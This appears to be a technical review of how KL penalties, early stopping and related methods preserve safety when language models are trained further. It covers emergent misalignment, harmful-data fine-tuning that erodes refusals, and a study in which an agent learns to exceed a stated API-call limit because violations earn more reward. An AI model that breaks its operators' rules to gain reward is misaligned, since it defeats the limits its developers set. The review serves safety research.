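In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on five sets of unsafe prompts before and after training. The largest has 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The others cover hate speech (178), physical dangers (100), harmful questions (100) and polarising topics (40). One classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

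With RLVR, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1), and the harmfulness score barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the share rose by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining safety.

The average hides large differences between models. These are the shares of harmful answers on the BeaverTails prompts:

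| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
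| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On these prompts, the harmful rate fell only for the mathematics model and rose in the other four RLVR runs. The mathematics model started with a rate more than four times that of the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, and after training its rate was still well above those of the other RLVR models. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 5.8 points, which is nearly four standard errors and so unlikely to be noise.

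Supervised fine-tuning damaged safety training more than RLVR did, but it also improved the models' mathematics much more. On AIME 2024, the two supervised models rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the RLVR model with the same starting point reached 16.7%, a gain of one problem. Its scores on two easier mathematics tests rose by less than a point. A model that hardly changes is unlikely to lose its safety training. The supervised models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

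The study by Cho and colleagues doesn't isolate the KL penalty either. They trained no model with β = 0 for comparison, and they don't give the settings for the RLVR models they downloaded. They list a KL coefficient of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter runs and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter run. Their results are evidence about RLVR with a very weak penalty, which may have had no effect.

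### When success and safety are independent

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. They assume that each response follows one of a finite number of paths, and that each path has a fixed chance g of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance s of being safe. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the average safety of responses to a prompt changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β).

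The covariance and the average are over the reference model's paths. If s and g are independent, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged.

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20% of its attempts. Half of those successes break a safety rule, but no failed attempt does, so 90% of all attempts are safe. The optimal policy makes successful attempts more common, including the unsafe ones, and the penalty preserves safety here only by limiting how much the agent learns. At β = 5, 88% of attempts are safe. At β = 0.5, 68% are safe, and as β approaches zero the share falls to 50%, because almost every attempt succeeds and half of the successes are unsafe.

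Independence is plausible for mathematics because almost every answer to a mathematics problem is harmless, so s hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, and the safety tests use prompts that are absent from training. For a request for help with a crime, the formula predicts no change, because no answer receives a mathematics reward. This prediction leaves out the side effect described earlier, which is how harmless training usually damages safety. Updates made for mathematics change the answers to other prompts through the shared weights.

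When independence fails, Cho and colleagues fall back on a worst-case bound:

|change in safety| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E[ (π*(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ],

with the average taken over the reference model. For a small β and a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on success, so χ² equals 1/q − 1 for a pass rate q. At a pass rate of 20%, the bound is 2, which rules out nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1. At 90% it is 0.33. A tighter version of the same argument halves these numbers, because a score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Even so, at a pass rate of 90% the bound still allows a loss of 17 points. The true limit there is 10 points, because conditioning on success moves only 10% of the probability.

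### Rewards for breaking rules

Success and safety can also conflict directly. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes tasks built for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in which an agent can finish the work within the stated rules but earns more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completes jobs using local computation and calls to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the tools don't enforce the limit. Extra calls let the agent do more real work, so a reward that measures the work accurately still favours breaking the limit.

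Shen trained one model with GRPO on the task reward alone and another on the task reward minus 1 for any violation. The table gives results from 48 attempts in each condition.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With violation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule under the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished safely under the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
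| Work done with more calls allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who measured only the work would see the model trained on the task reward alone as an improvement. The model also did more when it had permission to make extra calls, so it had gained real skill along with the habit of breaking the limit. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained the conflict, the model broke the rule profitably in 97.9% of test attempts on this task after 128 updates.

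In such a case, a KL penalty strong enough to limit violations would also block most of the useful learning. Suppose a violation earns 0.2 more reward than following the rule, and the reference model breaks the rule 27.1% of the time. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy breaks it 98% of the time. Keeping the rate below 30% requires β of at least 1.4, and a skill worth 0.2 in reward would then get the same limited boost as the violation. If 1 is subtracted from the reward for each violation, breaking the rule earns 0.8 less than following it. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy then almost never breaks the rule and can still learn the task.

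The direct penalty works only if it exceeds the largest gain from a violation and a program can detect the violation. Its effect carries over to some rules outside training. Shen tested the models on release tasks in which the evidence needed for approval changed partway through. Safe completion was 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone and 89.1% for the model trained with the violation penalty, and both models completed all the work. Transfer was weaker when training covered only software validation and the test was a budget task, with profitable violations falling from 45.2% to 27.4%. Adding the violation penalty after the model had learned to break rules only partly reversed that behavior.

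Some violations appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none. On one group of nine cases, the starting model had no violations in 36 attempts, but its true violation rate could still have been as high as about 8%. As the earlier figures on rare behaviours showed, a behaviour that occurs at such a rate can become common with only a small KL.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice and expressed hostile views when asked unrelated questions.

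*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The loss was the usual one plus 0.1 times the KL between the fine-tuned model and the original, computed on the same examples. The text was fixed and both models' full next-token distributions were available, so the problems with the k1, k2 and k3 estimators did not arise. A language model then judged the answers to 24 open-ended questions.

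The penalty reduced the share of misaligned answers to these general questions from 25.29% to 2.21% after legal training and from 19.75% to 1.58% after medical training. The original model's rate was 0.08%. Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, either selected from an existing dataset or answered by the original model. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage in the training domain.

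| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Selected examples | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 54.1 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 2.5 / 23.4 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 1.6 / 17.3 |

The penalty helped on general questions even though the trainer never computed it on them. One explanation is that the same internal shift, towards a malicious persona, produces the bad answers both inside and outside the training domain, so limiting the shift on legal questions would limit it everywhere. By contrast, a penalty computed on the training prompts may not measure the loss of an unrelated skill, such as counting objects in pictures.

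The second number in each cell measures how well the model learned what the data taught. A defence that stops a model from learning to write insecure code may also stop it from learning useful things. The penalty reduced learning from the training data by between a third and two thirds, while the mixed-in examples barely reduced it, so part of the penalty's protection comes from the model learning less. A weaker penalty sometimes prevented most of the misalignment without this loss of learning. With a coefficient of 0.03, general misalignment after code training fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model still learned almost everything in the data. After legal training, the same coefficient reduced general misalignment only to 18.4%.

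With the penalty, 2.3% of the model's general answers were incoherent after training on legal data, compared with 15.0% when selected examples were mixed in and 22.7% with no defence. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty also left less general misalignment than the selected examples on three of the four datasets. These are single runs, however, and a repeated entry for legal data with the same coefficient gives 2.96% instead of 2.21%, so small differences mean little.

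It is hard to predict which harmless tasks the penalty will keep a model from learning. On three versions of arithmetic with altered operators, such as plus and times exchanged, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model also started at 0%, but it reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

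A likely reason is that the original model gives almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, whereas it probably already gives Faroese answers a reasonable probability because they are phrases copied from a passage. But this confidence in the original answer doesn't by itself explain a complete failure. If the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million and the coefficient is 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 0.69 under a reverse-KL penalty, or 0.91 under a forward one. Training must have stopped well short of the optimum in its single epoch, or the code must have scaled the penalty, making it stronger than the coefficient suggests.

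All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO, but they measured only its accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty prevents emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66% with no penalty and to 87.66% at β = 0.1, a difference within the variation between seeds. At β = 1, it fell to 61.3%.

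### Timing and early stopping

The protection a KL penalty provides can fade quickly once the penalty is removed. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but according to Kaczér and colleagues, a little further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in a single domain, and is more stable. The penalty can keep a model's misalignment narrow, but once it is removed, the training data move the model back towards broad misalignment.

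A different kind of unwanted learning gave the opposite result. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students on mathematical reasoning written by a copy of the same model that had been told to love a particular animal. Students tend to pick up the preference even after filtering removes every mention of the animal. They added a forward-KL penalty, kept it constant for the first of three epochs and then reduced it steadily to zero. With the penalty, the probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, and the students kept nearly all of their gain in mathematics. A penalty in the first epoch alone worked better than one in the last epoch alone.

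In this case, the protection continued after the penalty ended. The data may explain the difference, since reasoning about arithmetic contains only a faint trace of a favourite animal, while thousands of examples of bad medical advice keep pushing the model toward the same behaviour. A preference for an animal is also very different from a safety failure, so developers shouldn't assume that an early penalty will be enough to protect a model trained on harmful data.

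The timing of emergent misalignment suggests a simpler defence. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and saved checkpoints during training. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how to treat a person who has betrayed your trust. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with one seed.

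In the seven affected runs, misalignment appeared only after the models had learned most of the coding task. Stopping at the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure copy kept 93% of the task skill on average. Five runs kept at least 90%, and the other two kept 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40.

Early stopping needs no reference model and doesn't change the loss, but it requires a good test for misalignment. Finding no significant difference in 720 completions doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe, and choosing the latest one that passes favours checkpoints that passed by luck. Early stopping also worked less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data, where learning the task and becoming untruthful were harder to separate. It avoided the problem in 67% of those cases.

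It is hard to tell how much a KL penalty adds to early stopping without a direct comparison. In reinforcement learning against a learned reward, the penalty acted much like early stopping, so some of its benefit in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues may also come from slower learning. If misalignment does appear late in training, a penalty that fades during training would also be weakest then.

### Opening tokens and safety prompts

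A trainer can concentrate the constraint where safety training has had most effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If a chat model begins with "I cannot", it will almost certainly go on to refuse. If fine-tuning changes that opening, the rest of the refusal usually disappears too. They therefore replaced the usual fine-tuning loss at each token with

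−(2/b_t) · log σ( b_t · δ_t ),

where δ_t is the token's log-ratio against the safety-trained model, σ is the logistic function and b_t sets how tightly the loss holds position t. They used b = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2·σ(−b_t·δ_t). This factor is 1 at the start, when the models agree. Once a token is 7.4 times more probable than under the safety-trained model (δ_t = 2), the factor is 0.54 at the first position, 0.04 at the next four and 0.90 after that. Training therefore nearly stops changing how responses open but continues to change the rest. After training on harmful examples, this method preserved far more refusals than ordinary fine-tuning did, with similar accuracy on harmless tasks. Unlike a KL penalty, it never pulls a token's probability back down. It also wouldn't help against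 an agent that starts a task properly and breaks a rule at its fortieth step.

The other option is to compute the KL on safety prompts, using the separate-prompt penalty described earlier. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, did this in supervised fine-tuning, in which an attacker mixes harmful examples into a customer's data. They penalised the forward KL from the original model on up to 200 harmful prompts with safe answers. They also changed the task gradient whenever it conflicted with the safety gradient, meaning that their dot product was negative:

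new task gradient = g_task − ( g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖² ) · g_safe

This removes only the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. If g_safe is (0, 1) and g_task is (3, −1), the new task gradient is (3, 0).

Yi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify film reviews, using 1,000 examples, 20% of which were harmful. Each defence had 100 safety examples.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
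|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| Safety examples, with gradient correction | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| KL on safety examples, with gradient correction | 4.4% | 93.5% |

Most of the improvement over simply mixing in safety examples came from the gradient correction, and KL added a further 7.3 points. KL helped much more when data were scarce. With ten safety examples and the gradient correction, 4.6% of answers were harmful with KL, compared with 31.5% when the model learned the refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. At each position, the original model's distribution gives a target for every token in the vocabulary, while a written refusal identifies only one correct token. The KL version needed almost twice as much memory and time because it also had to run the reference model. Yi and colleagues didn't report how KL performs without the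 gradient correction. The safety examples and test prompts came from versions of the same collection, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

Kaczér and colleagues mixed the original model's own answers into training, which also amounts to a forward-KL penalty on separate prompts. In their experiments, this left in-domain learning intact, while a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data impaired it.

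### Safety after further fine-tuning

A developer who releases a model's weights can't make later users apply any of these penalties. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models of several sizes to be safe, then fine-tuned them without these penalties on grade-school mathematics, using a range of learning rates, both with and without LoRA. As the KL from the safety-trained model grew, both safety and helpfulness scores fell, though less for larger models.

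Helpfulness collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token in all the models, and most of the settings tested stayed below that level. Over a 100-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats, far too much for a KL bound to guarantee anything about refusals. The measurement is still a useful warning sign, but it is a correlation, like the link between KL and forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Safety had also often deteriorated before helpfulness collapsed.

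Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make safety last by changing the first stage. Their objective maximises the reward of the worst policy that later fine-tuning could reach within a given KL. For each prompt, this replaces the average reward with

−λ · log E[ exp( −r(y)/λ ) ],

where a smaller λ gives more weight to low-reward responses. Take one policy that always earns a safety reward of 0.9, and another that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The second is fragile because it already produces unsafe responses, and a small KL is enough to make them common.

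For small changes, the best λ is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the KL allowed in later training. With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, this gives values from 0.35 to 0.09, and λ = 0.2 worked best in practice. After fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions, models trained this way refused more harmful requests than GRPO models did. After the mathematics training, the Mistral model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge and coding were close to those of the GRPO model, so the method didn't simply prevent later learning.

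In this first stage, the reference for the ordinary KL penalty is the model from before safety training, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the behaviour that the developer is trying to remove. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that lowering β, which let the policy move further from that reference, helped their method find policies whose safety better survived later fine-tuning. A developer may therefore want a weak penalty while teaching a model to refuse, and then use the resulting model as the reference for all later training.
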